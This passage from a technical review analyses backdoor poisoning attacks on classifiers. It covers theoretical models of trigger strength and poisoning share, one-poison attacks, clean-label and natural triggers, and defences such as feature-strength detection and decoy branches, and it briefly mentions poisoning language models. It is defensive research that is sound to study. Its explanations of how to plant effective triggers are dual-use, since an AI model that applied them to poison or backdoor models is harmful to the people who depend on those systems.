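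Now suppose the inputs fill the whole number line, the positive numbers are dogs, and every classifier is a cut-off point. The trigger must not change the true label, so a triggered dog is still a positive number. A classifier that labels it "cat" would need a cut-off above that number, which would also mislabel the ordinary dogs below the cut-off, so the capacity is zero.

Capacity is necessary in this setting because a successful attack requires a classifier that fits both the clean and poisoned examples without error, however many clean examples there are. If every classifier that fits the poisoned examples is wrong on some share of ordinary inputs, each will misclassify some example in a large enough clean set. Capacity is also sufficient because, when a classifier that fits both sets exists, the learner can find one with zero training error. Standard results in learning theory then guarantee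 that any such classifier will be accurate on new clean and triggered inputs, given enough examples of each.

The claim that an attack needs unused space depends heavily on requiring the learner to fit the data perfectly. In Seddik and Seddik's model, the normally distributed clouds of data fill every direction and overlap, so there is no unused space. An attack can still succeed on up to 98.5% of triggered inputs, because the learner accepts some errors and the attacker needs only a region where clean data are rare.

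Manoj and Blum also describe a case in which the learner could notice the attack. If the trigger's length is at most the gap between the clean data and the decision boundary, and the learner requires a gap of that size, no classifier can reach zero loss on a training set with enough poisoned examples.

### When a single poisoned example is enough

In Manoj and Blum's analysis, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs grows with the complexity of the classifiers and with the success rate the attacker wants. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that one poisoned example can be enough. That example is r·u, a random direction u multiplied by a large number r, with the target label and no image content under the trigger.

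The argument for linear classifiers is short. Let a positive score mean the target class, and let training balance small weights against errors, with C as the importance of errors. Every example that does not yet have the right label by a score of at least 1 pulls the weights towards itself. If the poisoned example is still pulling, it contributes C·r along u. Let R be the length of the longest clean input and τ the largest cosine between u and any clean input. The n clean inputs can then contribute at most C·nτR in the opposite direction, so the score of the poisoned example is at least

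C · r · (r − nτR).

Once r is large enough for this to exceed 1, the example must score at least 1. At test time, the attacker adds a large enough multiple of the same vector to outweigh any score the classifier gives to a clean input.

If clean data have no component along direction u, then τ = 0 and r only has to exceed 1/√C, regardless of training set size. Peinemann and colleagues show that the poisoned linear model then gives exactly the same outputs on clean inputs as the model trained without the poisoned example. Content stays tied to its own class most clearly in this case, since the trigger's weight multiplies a quantity that is zero in every clean input.

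Otherwise the required length of the poisoned example grows with n, the number of training images. With 50,000 training images and τ = 0.1, the guarantee requires a poisoned example about 5,000 times as long as the longest clean image. Pixel values have a maximum, so no real image file could hold such a vector. Peinemann and colleagues report that much shorter examples worked on standard datasets, but they do not settle whether a defender would spot them.

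For neural networks, the proof covers those whose neurons set negative values to zero (ReLU networks) and which have no offsets. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number k multiplies its output by k. For a poisoned example p, this gives

f(x + k·p) = k · f(p + x/k).

As k grows, the picture's share of the input, x/k, shrinks to almost nothing. The input is then in effect only the poisoned example, so the trigger works by overwhelming the picture's content. The proof also requires very wide layers and weights that stay close to their random starting values, so it describes a network whose features are much closer to frozen than learned. Learned features make a backdoor easier to plant in the quadratic-neuron model, but a backdoor can exist without them if the trigger is strong enough.

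### Why a stronger trigger can leave a weaker trace

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, found that a stronger training trigger can hurt the attacker, whereas in the work covered so far a stronger trigger always helped. They study linear classifiers on two normally distributed classes when the number of input dimensions is comparable to the number of training examples, as it often is with images. They vary the trigger's strength in the training data but keep it fixed at test time, because an attacker can edit training images freely but may be limited to, say, a small sticker on a real road sign.

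The quantity that matters is the learned alignment with the trigger, which is the classifier's weight along the trigger's direction. For a squared loss it has the form

alignment = a·α / (b + c·α²),

where a, b and c are positive and do not depend on α. Alignment therefore rises at first, peaks at α = √(b/c) and then falls towards zero. A weak trigger leaves little imprint. A very strong one needs only a tiny weight to give the poisoned images the right score, and training has no reason to increase the weight further. For the logistic loss, which is the two-class version of the softmax loss, the alignment eventually falls at least as fast as (log α)/α.

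The linear solution of Seddik and Seddik contains the same rise and fall, which makes it possible to see where the apparent conflict comes from. Their exact weights for S = 1.5, T = 1 and π = 0.01 give these results:

| Strength in training | Weight along the trigger | Success with the same strength at test | Success with test strength fixed at 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.037 | 14% | 37% |
| 14 | −0.059 | 63% | 63% |
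| 40 | −0.038 | 96% | 36% |

When the test trigger is as strong as the training trigger, its extra strength more than makes up for the smaller weight. Wang and colleagues make that assumption, as do Seddik and Seddik, so their success rates keep rising as the trigger gets stronger. If the test trigger's strength is fixed, the success rate peaks and then falls with the weight. The fall would be steeper in the quadratic neuron, because β eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/α².

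Flynn and colleagues saw the same pattern in ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, trained to separate two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the training set poisoned. As they strengthened a 2×2-pixel corner trigger in the training images, success with a fixed test trigger rose and then fell. Among triggers along different axes of the data's covariance, those along low-variance axes worked best. This agrees with their theorem for squared loss and with Wang and colleagues' work, and it extends the result beyond linear models.

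Clean accuracy rose with the strength of the training trigger, which fits the earlier prediction that the model learns to treat dog features as evidence for "cat" mainly when the trigger is too faint to detect reliably.

Under the squared-loss formula, if 5% of the training set is poisoned and the content signal's strength parameter is 1, alignment with content rises from 0.45 at zero trigger strength to 0.49 for a very strong trigger.

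This rise improves clean accuracy only because the training set is limited. A classifier trained on few examples per dimension picks up random noise in its weights, and a stronger content signal stands out more against that noise. In a calculation based on CIFAR-10, the noise made up about 20% of the variance of the classifier's output. With unlimited data, the noise would vanish and accuracy would no longer depend on the size of the content weight. Seddik and Seddik assume unlimited data in their theory, which helps explain why they find almost no change in clean accuracy.

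### Whether the number or the share of poisoned images matters

Seddik and Seddik measure how much data an attacker must poison as a share of the source class, while Manoj and Blum measure it as a number of examples. The difference becomes important as datasets grow. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that poisoning language models of very different sizes takes a nearly constant number of malicious documents, even as their share of the training set shrinks.

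Seddik and Seddik present the π^(−1/4) law as a theoretical counterpart of that finding, but it explains only part of it. If the number of poisoned examples stays constant while the clean data grow 16-fold, π falls by a factor of 16, and under their formula the trigger must be twice as strong. With frozen features, it would have to be four times as strong. If a constant number of poisoned examples were enough, the trigger would not need to be any stronger. Manoj and Blum show that a constant number is enough for triggers in a direction that clean data leave unused. A phrase that almost never occurs in ordinary text may come close to that condition, although their theorem is about classifiers, not language models.

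Wang and colleagues left open what happens when the poisoned share ρ shrinks towards zero. Their upper bound on the error for triggered inputs contains a factor of 1/ρ. With one poisoned example among n, that factor is n, and the bound may be too large to guarantee anything. Peinemann and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the poisoned example grow with the dataset, or by placing it in an unused direction.

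How much clean data vary along the trigger therefore accounts for most of the disagreement. The small-π formula for learned features can be written as

α = s · (q/π)^(1/4),

where s is again the standard deviation of clean data along the trigger. Halving s makes up for a 16-fold cut in the poisoned share. As s approaches zero, the required strength does too, for any share above zero, which matches what Wang and colleagues and Manoj and Blum found for unused directions.

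In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a fine checkerboard lies in a direction of low variance, while an even tint across the picture lies in a direction of high variance. If the formula carried over to real networks, a checkerboard could be much fainter than a tint and still work as a trigger. But the formula describes variance in the raw input, and the early layers of a trained network can magnify some patterns and suppress others before the read-out uses them.

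## Experiments that vary the training images

The mathematical models simplify the network, the data or both, but researchers can study real networks by changing the images that carry the trigger, training a new network and measuring whether the trigger still works. If everything else in training stays the same, the change in the images must have caused any difference larger than the random variation between training runs.

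### Making the target class hard to recognise

Turner and colleagues varied the images that carried the trigger in a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, in which every poisoned image kept its correct label. The trigger was a black-and-white pattern in one corner. For some networks, they added it to otherwise unaltered images of the target class. For others, they distorted the images first, but slightly enough that the labels still looked right to a person.

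Their more effective distortion was an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the pixels calculated to raise a classifier's loss. They calculated it on a separate, fully trained network, because an attacker has no access to the network that will later train on the data. Their other method used an image generator to move each picture a fifth of the way towards a picture from another class.

| Pictures under the trigger | Labels | Poisoned images | Result |
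|---|---|---|---|
| Random pictures, unaltered | mostly wrong | 75 | very effective |
| Target class, unaltered | correct | 1,250 | above 50% success for one class in ten |
| Target class, perturbed | correct | 75 | above 50% success for half the classes |

The basic account predicts this pattern, because an easily recognised cat leaves little error for the trigger to reduce. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty as competition between the trigger and ordinary target-class content that already supports the label.

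Larger distortions led to higher success rates. Two cruder methods also had higher success rates than using unaltered pictures: blending each picture with a photograph from another dataset, and calculating the perturbation on a network with a different design and different training data. Because these methods alter the pictures differently, the difficulty the altered pictures share is a more likely cause of the higher success rates than a side effect of one method.

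Making a picture harder to classify does not always strengthen the attack. When Turner and colleagues added random noise to the pictures before adding the trigger, a little noise usually made the attack more effective, but a lot made it fail. Their explanation is that a very noisy picture has no content for the trigger to outweigh, so the network can fit the label with a link to the trigger that is too weak to work on a clear picture of another class.

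The two-feature model gives the same result. Content was 1 for a dog and 0 for a cat, with a = 10 and b = −5. Suppose noise moves a cat picture's content value to 0.5, where its score is 0 without the trigger. Any negative trigger weight then produces the label "cat", but with a weight of −1, a real dog with the trigger still scores 4 and is labeled "dog". If a perturbation instead moves the cat picture's content value to 1, its score without the trigger is 5. The trigger weight must then fall below −5 to fit the label "cat", so the model also labels a real dog with the trigger "cat".

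Again, we cannot tell from success rates whether the trigger outweighs the dog features or turns them off. But Turner and colleagues found that the network kept misclassifying the perturbed pictures when they lacked the trigger, so it was relying on the trigger to fit those pictures' labels.

Random cropping and flipping, which many training routines apply to each picture, made the one-corner trigger almost useless. A version repeated in all four corners, which remains visible after cropping and flipping, worked better with these changes than without them. Turner and colleagues suggest that the changes make the whole classification task harder and so encourage the network to rely on the trigger.

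They also trained networks on a much fainter trigger, which changed each affected pixel by 16 brightness levels out of 255. Whenever this faint trigger succeeded on more than 20% of test images, the full-strength pattern succeeded on nearly all of them. The linear models predict an effect in this direction.

### Features attached to another class's label

If an adversarial perturbation adds dog features to a picture of a cat, the "clean-label" image is mislabelled with respect to those features. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues tested this idea in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), using an attack with no trigger. To make the CIFAR-10 dataset useless for training, they perturbed every training image by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255 and kept the original labels.

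An 18-layer network trained on these images classified 99.99% of them correctly but only 6.25% of clean test images, less than the 10% expected from guessing. Random noise of the same small size reduced test accuracy only from 94.6% to 90.5%, so the size of the change does not explain its effect.

In another version, Fowl and colleagues perturbed all the pictures in each class towards one other class. A network trained on dog pictures that were perturbed towards "cat" but still labeled "dog" classified clean cats as dogs, because it had learned to associate cat features with the dog label.

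They confirmed this by changing the labels instead of the pictures. When they gave each perturbed image the label that the original, clean-trained network assigned to it, accuracy on clean test images rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. The perturbations must therefore contain much of what a network needs to recognise the other class. As a control, they used the same network to label photographs of house numbers, and training on those did not give comparable accuracy. This rules out the explanation that the network's labels were enough regardless of the pictures.

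Backdoor attacks leave most of the training set clean, and Fowl and colleagues' results suggest that this matters a great deal. When 10% of the training images were clean and 90% were perturbed, test accuracy was 85.3%, compared with 82.3% for a network trained on the clean 10% alone. The small clean share had almost completely prevented the confusion.

A likely reason is that the visible dog matches the label "dog" in both groups of pictures, while the faint added features match it only in the perturbed group. A network that relies on the visible content can therefore fit every label. The network might instead learn to tell the two groups apart and treat them differently. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations. Either way, the result is consistent with the earlier prediction that ordinary pictures keep visible content associated with its true class.

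### A trigger that never appears in training

Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, left the trigger out of the training images. They photographed ten volunteers wearing accessories that served as triggers, such as sunglasses and fake beards. The attack was meant to make a face recognition network identify a person wearing the accessory as someone else.

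The researchers perturbed some pictures of the target person without the accessory. They chose perturbations that would change the network's weights in roughly the same way as training on mislabelled pictures of the source person wearing it.

The sunglasses attack succeeded 98% to 100% of the time for all five pairs of people tested when a tenth of the target person's pictures were perturbed by up to 16 brightness levels. Adding real, correctly labeled photographs of the target person in sunglasses was much less effective and failed completely for four of the pairs. Unaltered pictures also worked poorly on CIFAR-10.

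For the fifth pair, the attack succeeded 82% of the time. Sunglasses made the network misidentify that pair's source person 26% of the time even when the training set contained no added photographs. Dao and colleagues suspected that the target person's ordinary eyeglasses acted as a weak version of the trigger. Success fell sharply when they removed the training pictures with the strongest trigger-like features, which supports this explanation.

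They conclude that the perturbations contain features of both the source person and the accessory, and that the network learns the accessory indirectly as a feature of the target class. The evidence for the first conclusion is stronger. They removed every picture of the source person from a training set and labeled the perturbed pictures with that person's name. A network trained on this set recognized 75% of the source person's real pictures and misidentified none of 200 strangers as that person. This test used perturbations of up to 32 brightness levels, twice the limit in the main experiments.

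For the sunglasses, the evidence is that the perturbations resemble their shape when magnified. A similar relabelling test would be more convincing. It would train a network on the perturbed pictures with the label "sunglasses" and then check whether the network recognises real sunglasses.

The accessory also wasn't enough by itself. The fake beard caused the network to misidentify the source person as the target 98.7% of the time, but other people only 12.5% of the time. For sunglasses, the figures were 97.5% and 13.9%. This fits the version of the account in which the trigger and the source content act jointly, but a purely additive network could behave the same way if the perturbations also weakened the link between the source person's face and that person's own label.

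### Natural features as triggers

If networks learn triggers in the same way as other features, it may be impossible to identify a trigger from the dataset alone. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that the defender must also assume something about natural images or the attack.

In one of their examples, they generated images of hats with graphics software and pasted them onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet without changing any labels. A classifier trained on this dataset shifted towards the answer "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. Cats in hats are rare but plausible, so a detector that flagged these pictures might also flag genuine photographs. Conversely, a natural feature can act as a trigger, as the tennis ball described earlier does in a dataset that nobody has altered.

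*Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) provides further evidence that ordinary features can serve as triggers. It draws its triggers from Open Images, a large photograph collection. Models trained on the resulting datasets responded reliably to the triggers and lost only a little clean accuracy.

Khaddaj and colleagues then show that existing defences depend on their own assumptions. Some assume that poisoned images have unusual representations, and others that the trigger is small. Another approach assumes that poisoned images do not help the network classify clean ones, but a clean-label attack can violate this assumption because its images have correct labels. Certified defences guarantee a correct answer if the number of poisoned images stays below some limit, but they need ordinary features to appear in more training images than the attacker can alter, and many useful features are too rare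 to meet this requirement.

The argument is convincing for hats, but detection is often easier than it implies. A defender who knows what dogs look like can notice a dog labeled "cat". Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to check a CIFAR-10 training set with 100 dirty-label poisoned images. About 20 of those were among the 300 images with the highest loss, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. Having trusted images is also an assumption in Khaddaj and colleagues' sense, but often a reasonable one.

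### Support, strength and detection

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They call the training images that contain a feature its support. In the red-square example, the trigger's support is the 500 poisoned images. A feature's strength is the gain in performance from one more training image that contains it. They measure performance by the margin, which is the model's score for an image's label minus its highest score for any other class.

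Suppose p training images contain the trigger, and each network trains on a random fraction α of the dataset. The assumption is that

s_trigger(αp) ≥ s_φ(αp) + δ

for some positive δ and every other feature φ with exactly p supporting images. With 500 poisoned images and networks trained on half the data, this compares the features' strengths at 250 images.

The defender doesn't know which images contain the trigger, so the method has to search for them. Khaddaj and colleagues train 100,000 networks on random subsets and estimate how much each training image raises or lowers the margin of every other image. They can then approximate the strength of any feature by taking the average effect that the images containing it have on one another and subtracting the average effect that the remaining images have on them. Poisoned images should score highly, because training on each one helps the network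 learn the trigger and so fit the labels of the others.

If the assumption holds and the estimates are accurate enough, the poisoned images are the group with the highest score. Checking every possible group would take too long, so the algorithm starts with random groups and swaps images in and out to raise the score. It then removes the 10% of training images that appear most often in the resulting groups, or 20% in one experiment with many poisoned images.

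The table gives the percentage of triggered test images that the retrained networks classified correctly. The rival method is an earlier defence based on the assumption that training on poisoned images does not help a network classify clean ones. The last column gives the percentage chance that a poisoned image has a higher estimated trigger strength than a clean one, so 50 would mean that the estimate does not separate the two groups.

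| Experiment | Attack and poisoning ratio | No defence | Strongest feature removed | Rival method | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dirty-label, 1.5% | 19.9 | 85.1 | 86.2 | 99.9 |
| 2 | Dirty-label, 5% | 12.9 | 83.1 | 85.8 | 60.9 |
| 3 | Dirty-label, 1.5% | 49.6 | 84.1 | 85.6 | 98.0 |
| 4 | Dirty-label, 5% | 10.7 | 83.7 | 85.2 | 97.7 |
| 5 | Clean-label, perturbed, 1.5% | 75.6 | 83.7 | 85.9 | 99.9 |
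| 6 | Clean-label, perturbed, 5% | 41.9 | 84.8 | 86.1 | 99.9 |
| 7 | Clean-label, unaltered, 5% | 71.7 | 84.0 | 82.3 | 97.0 |
| 8 | Clean-label, unaltered, 10% | 52.1 | 84.7 | 71.3 | 98.3 |

The method largely removed the backdoor in all eight experiments but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Part of that drop comes from discarding clean images, which made up at least 4,250 of the 5,000 images removed in the experiments with a 1.5% ratio.

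### Is the trigger the strongest feature?

These results support the method more than they support the assumption behind it. The assumption failed in experiment 2. Networks trained on half the data had already learned the trigger so well that further poisoned images made no difference, and the trigger's measured strength was essentially zero. When Khaddaj and colleagues reduced each network's share of the data to 30%, the separation rose from 60.9% to 99.3%. They found the problem by measuring the trigger's strength directly, which requires knowing which images are poisoned. A real defender wouldn't know that, and would have to guess the right subset size or try several.

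The failure exposes a gap in their justification for the assumption. They argue that performance on triggered images is poor with no poisoned examples and good with all of them, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. But the steep rise need not occur at αp, where the method measures strength, so a trigger that is very easy to learn could look weak. For example, if the margin rises by 10 points over the first 75 poisoned images and then levels off, the average strength is about 0.13 points per image during the rise and zero at 250 images.

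Strength at one point on the learning curve is evidently different from the effectiveness of the finished attack, as experiments 2 and 5 illustrate. The attack in experiment 2 was one of the most damaging but had the worst separation. In experiment 5, separation was almost perfect, but the attack was the least damaging, reducing accuracy on triggered images from about 87% to 76%.

The separation figures also test a narrower claim than the assumption. They show that adding poisoned images affects other poisoned images more than clean ones, but they do not compare the trigger with natural features such as antlers or a rare breed of dog. The search for high-scoring groups comes closer to that comparison, since natural features could produce such groups too. In six experiments, a poisoned image had a more than 90% chance of receiving a higher final score than a clean one, but the chance was only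 74% in experiment 3 and 80% in experiment 4.

The rival method did better in six of the eight experiments, all except the two attacks on unaltered, correctly labeled pictures. Successful detection is therefore not evidence for the strongest-feature assumption in particular.

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that when a natural feature is stronger than the planted trigger, it would also make a better trigger, so there is no reason for a defence to single out the planted one. This is reasonable if the goal is a network without exploitable features, but it is less helpful for finding out whether anyone tampered with the data.

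### Triggers in normally trained models

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found 315 triggers in 56 downloaded models that had been trained on ordinary data. Their search keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts a candidate trigger step by step until the network assigns most images containing it to a chosen class. A size limit stops the trigger from covering too much of the image.

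A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one ImageNet classifier assign 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images to the target class. Across 20 CIFAR-10 networks, the best patches Tao and colleagues found for each network had an average success rate of 88%. The effect also appeared in text classifiers, where adding the word "tomatoes" could reverse a sentiment model's output on 90% of film reviews.

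One type of these triggers replaces half the picture with part of a picture from another class, so its success rate of nearly 100% is less surprising and is little evidence of hidden weaknesses. At the other extreme, subtle warping of the image had an average success rate of only 32%, and Tao and colleagues concluded that this attack has no natural equivalent.

Some researchers attribute natural triggers mainly to the training data. To test this, they constructed four triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks of different designs, then tried them on other networks trained on the same dataset. Most succeeded more than 70% of the time, although in three of the networks one type worked on only about half the images. A quirk of a single network could not explain this transfer. But the networks also shared other traits, such as convolutional layers, and the test did not vary the dataset,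 so it is weaker evidence of cause than experiments that altered the training images.

Retraining is a more direct test. Tao and colleagues continued training one network while generating new patch triggers for it to resist. The success rate of natural patches fell from 95% to 27%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 91.0%, but triggers made from half of another picture still worked every time.

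Natural and planted triggers can have the same effect on a network's predictions but may work differently inside it. An attacker who poisons the data can choose almost any pattern and let training attach it to the target class, whereas a search for a natural trigger in a normally trained network is limited to what the network has already learned. The two kinds of trigger are hard to compare using Khaddaj and colleagues' proposed measure of feature strength, because the exact patch found by a search may not appear in any training image.

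Defences do affect planted and natural backdoors differently. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images, then briefly retrains the network. Its designers intended it for planted backdoors, and Tao and colleagues found that it hardly affected natural ones. They argue that natural triggers use features the network needs to classify clean images, while planted triggers add their own. If they are right, a planted red square and a natural patch of cat-like texture could both make a network label a dog "cat", but through different neurons.

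## How quickly the trigger is learned during training

The experiments so far measured networks after training. Researchers have also tracked how quickly a network learns the trigger, because the shortcut hypothesis, a popular explanation of backdoors, predicts that the network learns it first. The hypothesis rests on simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple predictive patterns before complex ones. The square is simple because it never varies, while the appearance of cats does.

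The softmax update shows roughly why this matters. Suppose the 5,000 training cats come in 100 unrelated looks, with 50 images of each, and the network initially gives each class a probability of 10%. Each image labeled "cat" then has an error of 0.9. In one pass through the training set, the 450 poisoned images add 405 units of the square to the "cat" weights, while the 50 cats with any one look add only 45 units of that look. The cats outnumber the poisoned images 11 to 1, but their updates are spread over many features.

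With only 50 poisoned images, the square would get 45 units, the same as a single look. The trigger's head start should therefore shrink as poisoned images become rarer.

### Loss on poisoned and clean images

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) compared how quickly models learn poisoned and clean images under nine attacks on CIFAR-10. They poisoned 10% of the training set and recorded the average loss on each type of image over successive epochs (passes through the training set). The loss on poisoned images fell faster in all nine attacks and was almost zero after two epochs in six of them.

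The three exceptions were SIG, which adds a wave pattern to correctly labeled images, and two attacks that manipulate the network's internal representations, feature collision and the latent backdoor attack. Li and colleagues conclude that networks learn stronger attacks faster. These three attacks had the lowest success rates, but two of the rates were above 99%, so the evidence comes mainly from feature collision, which succeeded 88.5% of the time. A comparison that varied only the poisoning rate is more convincing. With the patch trigger from the original BadNets experiments, the loss on poisoned images fell fastest at 10% poisoning, slower at 5%, and slowest at 1%.

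Individual poisoned images can still be hard to find despite their lower average loss, because an ordinary network has also learned many clean images by the end of the 20th epoch. When Li and colleagues selected the 1% of CIFAR-10 training images with the lowest loss at that point, only 26% carried the patch, compared with the 10% expected by chance. The share carrying the patch was 21% for a subset of ImageNet and 89% for traffic signs.

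It rose to 100% on all three datasets when a modified training procedure pushed an image's loss back up whenever it fell below 0.5, which kept the clean images from catching up. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists several later defences that exploit the same kind of early difference.

### When poisoned images are slower to learn

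Li and colleagues argue that a successful trigger has to be easy to learn, since otherwise the attack would fail or need far more poisoned images. Wu and colleagues found counterexamples in their BackdoorBench experiments, where they trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with three attacks, at various poisoning rates and trigger strengths. The loss usually fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. In some BadNets runs it fell more slowly, yet the finished networks still had high attack success rates.

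Wu and colleagues suspect that random changes to the training pictures damaged the small patch. Turner and colleagues found that cropping and flipping can make a trigger in one corner almost useless. This could also explain why the Wu and Li studies disagree, because Li and colleagues trained the attacked networks without such changes. A direct test would be to train the same network on the same poisoned images with and without the random changes.

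Clean-label poisoning is a clearer exception. Wu and colleagues applied Li and colleagues' selection method to a label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training images poisoned. None of the 500 images it selected carried the trigger, although a random selection would have included about 25. The poisoned images must have had higher losses than many clean ones, perhaps because the attack makes their content hard to classify.

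At 10% poisoning, all 500 selected images carried the trigger. If that 10% refers to the whole training set, every image of the target class carried the trigger.

### Gradients that point the same way

Wu and colleagues attribute fast learning to the label that the poisoned images share. All of them push the network's weights towards one class, while clean images push towards ten. To measure this, they used each image's gradient, which gives the direction and size of the weight change that would raise its loss fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way. For each weight, they calculated how well the images agree:

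signal-to-noise ratio = (mean gradient)² / variance of the gradient.

If half the images have a gradient of 0.8 for some weight and the other half have 1.2, the mean is 1, the variance is 0.04 and the ratio of the squared mean to the variance is 25. If the values are −0.8 and 1.2 instead, the mean is 0.2, the variance is 1 and the ratio is only 0.04, because the gradients mostly cancel out.

These measurements come from one attack, Blended, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole picture. The average ratio was much higher for poisoned images than for clean ones at every poisoning rate and trigger strength, especially in early epochs. The poisoned images also had larger gradients, but at a poisoning rate of 0.1% there were too few of them to dominate the updates.

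Wu and colleagues also counted how often a network classified a training image correctly in one epoch and incorrectly in the next. This happened less often with poisoned images than with clean ones only when both the poisoning rate and the trigger strength were high enough.

These results fit the explanation but don't establish that the shared label is the cause, because the poisoned images also share a trigger. Clean cat images would make a better comparison than clean images of all ten classes, since they share a label too. If the ratio were still higher for poisoned images, the constant trigger would be the more likely reason.

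Gradients may also help explain why learning the trigger quickly does so little damage to ordinary classification. According to earlier work described by Peinemann and colleagues, a key property of backdoor attacks is that the gradients for the backdoor and for ordinary classification are orthogonal (at right angles). A small step that reduces one loss therefore leaves the other almost unchanged.

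Attacks have this property to different degrees. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study by Zhang and colleagues that found existing defences especially weak against attacks with low orthogonality. That study also divided training into two phases, in which the network learns the backdoor within a few epochs and then gradually learns the ordinary task. The slow BadNets runs do not fit this sequence.

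### Poison fraction, trigger size and model complexity

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, measured learning speed without following a network through time. They compared classifiers trained with different amounts of emphasis on the poisoned images:

total loss = clean loss + β · poisoned loss + λ · penalty on large weights.

A backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test images against β, the weight given to the loss on poisoned images during training. At β = 0 the poisoned images have no effect on training, and at β = 1 their loss counts fully. If the curve drops steeply near zero, the classifier can learn the trigger even when the poisoned images get little weight.

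The curves fell faster when more of the training data was poisoned and when the model was more complex, meaning it had a weaker penalty on large weights or more training epochs. In the simpler, two-class classifiers, larger patches and more visible patterns had the same effect.

A steep curve does not guarantee a successful attack, though. Cinà and colleagues rescaled the initial slope so that 1 is the steepest possible drop. For an 18-layer network trained for 10 epochs, the slope between β = 0 and β = 0.01 was 0.9955 at both 5% and 15% poisoning, but the attack succeeded 42% of the time at 5% and 88% at 15%.

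Cinà and colleagues found classifiers with restricted complexity and curved decision boundaries that did well on clean images and were hardly affected by the trigger. This is hard to explain under the simplest version of the shortcut hypothesis. If the trigger were easier to learn than the content in every sense, a heavily restricted classifier should learn the trigger and do poorly on the content.

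A likely reason is that the penalty limits the total weight that features can share. Content helps classify most of the training images, while the trigger helps with only the poisoned 10%. A flexible model can easily learn both, but in a restricted one the trigger may not reduce the loss enough to offset the penalty.

### A decoy branch for the trigger

In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network would use a simpler route for a trigger if one were available. They added a shallow branch with only two convolutional blocks alongside a 16-layer image classifier. Both received the whole image and fed into the same read-out, and the final prediction was the average of their probabilities. The researchers trained both together on poisoned CIFAR-10 data for five epochs.

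Under all five attacks, the shallow branch initially had a higher attack success rate and lower clean accuracy than the main network. This supports the hypothesis, since both received the same images and had equal weight in the prediction. But Zhu and colleagues had also given the shallow branch an attention layer, which amplifies selected regions of the image, to help it find the trigger. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of depth from that of attention.

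They also compared the gradients of the loss with respect to each branch's class scores. These gradients were equally large before training. During training, the shallow branch's gradients on poisoned images grew to more than 20 times the size of the main network's for BadNets, and more than 1,000 times for two clean-label attacks. On clean images, the ratio stayed near 1.

The large ratios are weaker evidence than they seem, because they partly result from averaging the probabilities. With equal weights, the gradient for a branch's score on the training label is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability the branch assigns to that label. If the shallow branch assigns 90% and the main network 1%, the ratio is 0.09 to 0.0099, or about 9. It would be the same if the main network assigned 99%. A large ratio can therefore be an effect of the shallow branch's lead rather than its cause,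 and it can occur even when the main network has already fitted the label.

The lead is also temporary. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that without further measures, the main network eventually learns the trigger too. Their defence adds four loss terms to keep the branches' representations and predictions apart, and discards the shallow branch after training. Across five attacks, the average attack success rate against the remaining network was 91% without the four terms and 0.5% with them. Simplicity bias alone therefore does not produce a lasting separation.

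The main network may still respond to the trigger even when the attack success rate is near zero. One of the added terms rewards the two branches for making different predictions. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, the shallow branch assigned a poisoned image to the target class, while the main network assigned it with near certainty to a different wrong class. The attack success rate counts this as a failure, although the trigger may have influenced the main network's prediction.

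The hypothesis also predicts that a shallow branch should capture simple triggers more reliably than complex ones. Zhu and colleagues varied the branch's design and measured the attack success rate (in percent) in the main network after removing the branch:

| Shallow branch | BadNets (patch) | Blended (overlay) | WaNet (warping) | Dynamic (varying pattern) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 0.0 | 0.0 | 81.7 | 86.3 |
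| Two blocks, no attention | 0.0 | 0.0 | 81.4 | 88.1 |
| Two blocks with attention | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Three blocks | 0.0 | 0.0 | 80.4 | 65.2 |

Every design of the defence removed the two simple, fixed triggers, even without attention. Only one design worked against the two complex triggers. This agrees with the prediction, but complexity was not the only difference. The two attacks with complex triggers, WaNet and Dynamic, also add triggers to some training images that keep their correct labels, which makes the link between trigger and target class harder to learn.

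The largest branch seems to have failed for another reason. According to Zhu and colleagues, it learned the Dynamic trigger quickly, but its confident predictions caused their weighting rule to give the main network more influence on poisoned images, so the main network learned the trigger too. All these runs used the added loss terms, so they are only indirect evidence about ordinary training.

### Learning speed and the choice of features

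Loss curves measure how easily a network fits the poisoned labels, but the loss depends only on the probability that the network gives each label. The two networks in the earlier three-activation example could therefore have identical loss curves throughout training, even though only one of them represented a triggered dog as a cat. If both gave triggered dogs a 98% probability of "cat" after two epochs, both would have a loss of 0.02 on those images.

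How quickly a network learns the trigger also does not show whether the trigger works alone or only together with the source content. A network might learn either rule within a few epochs, and both would reduce the loss on the poisoned training images.

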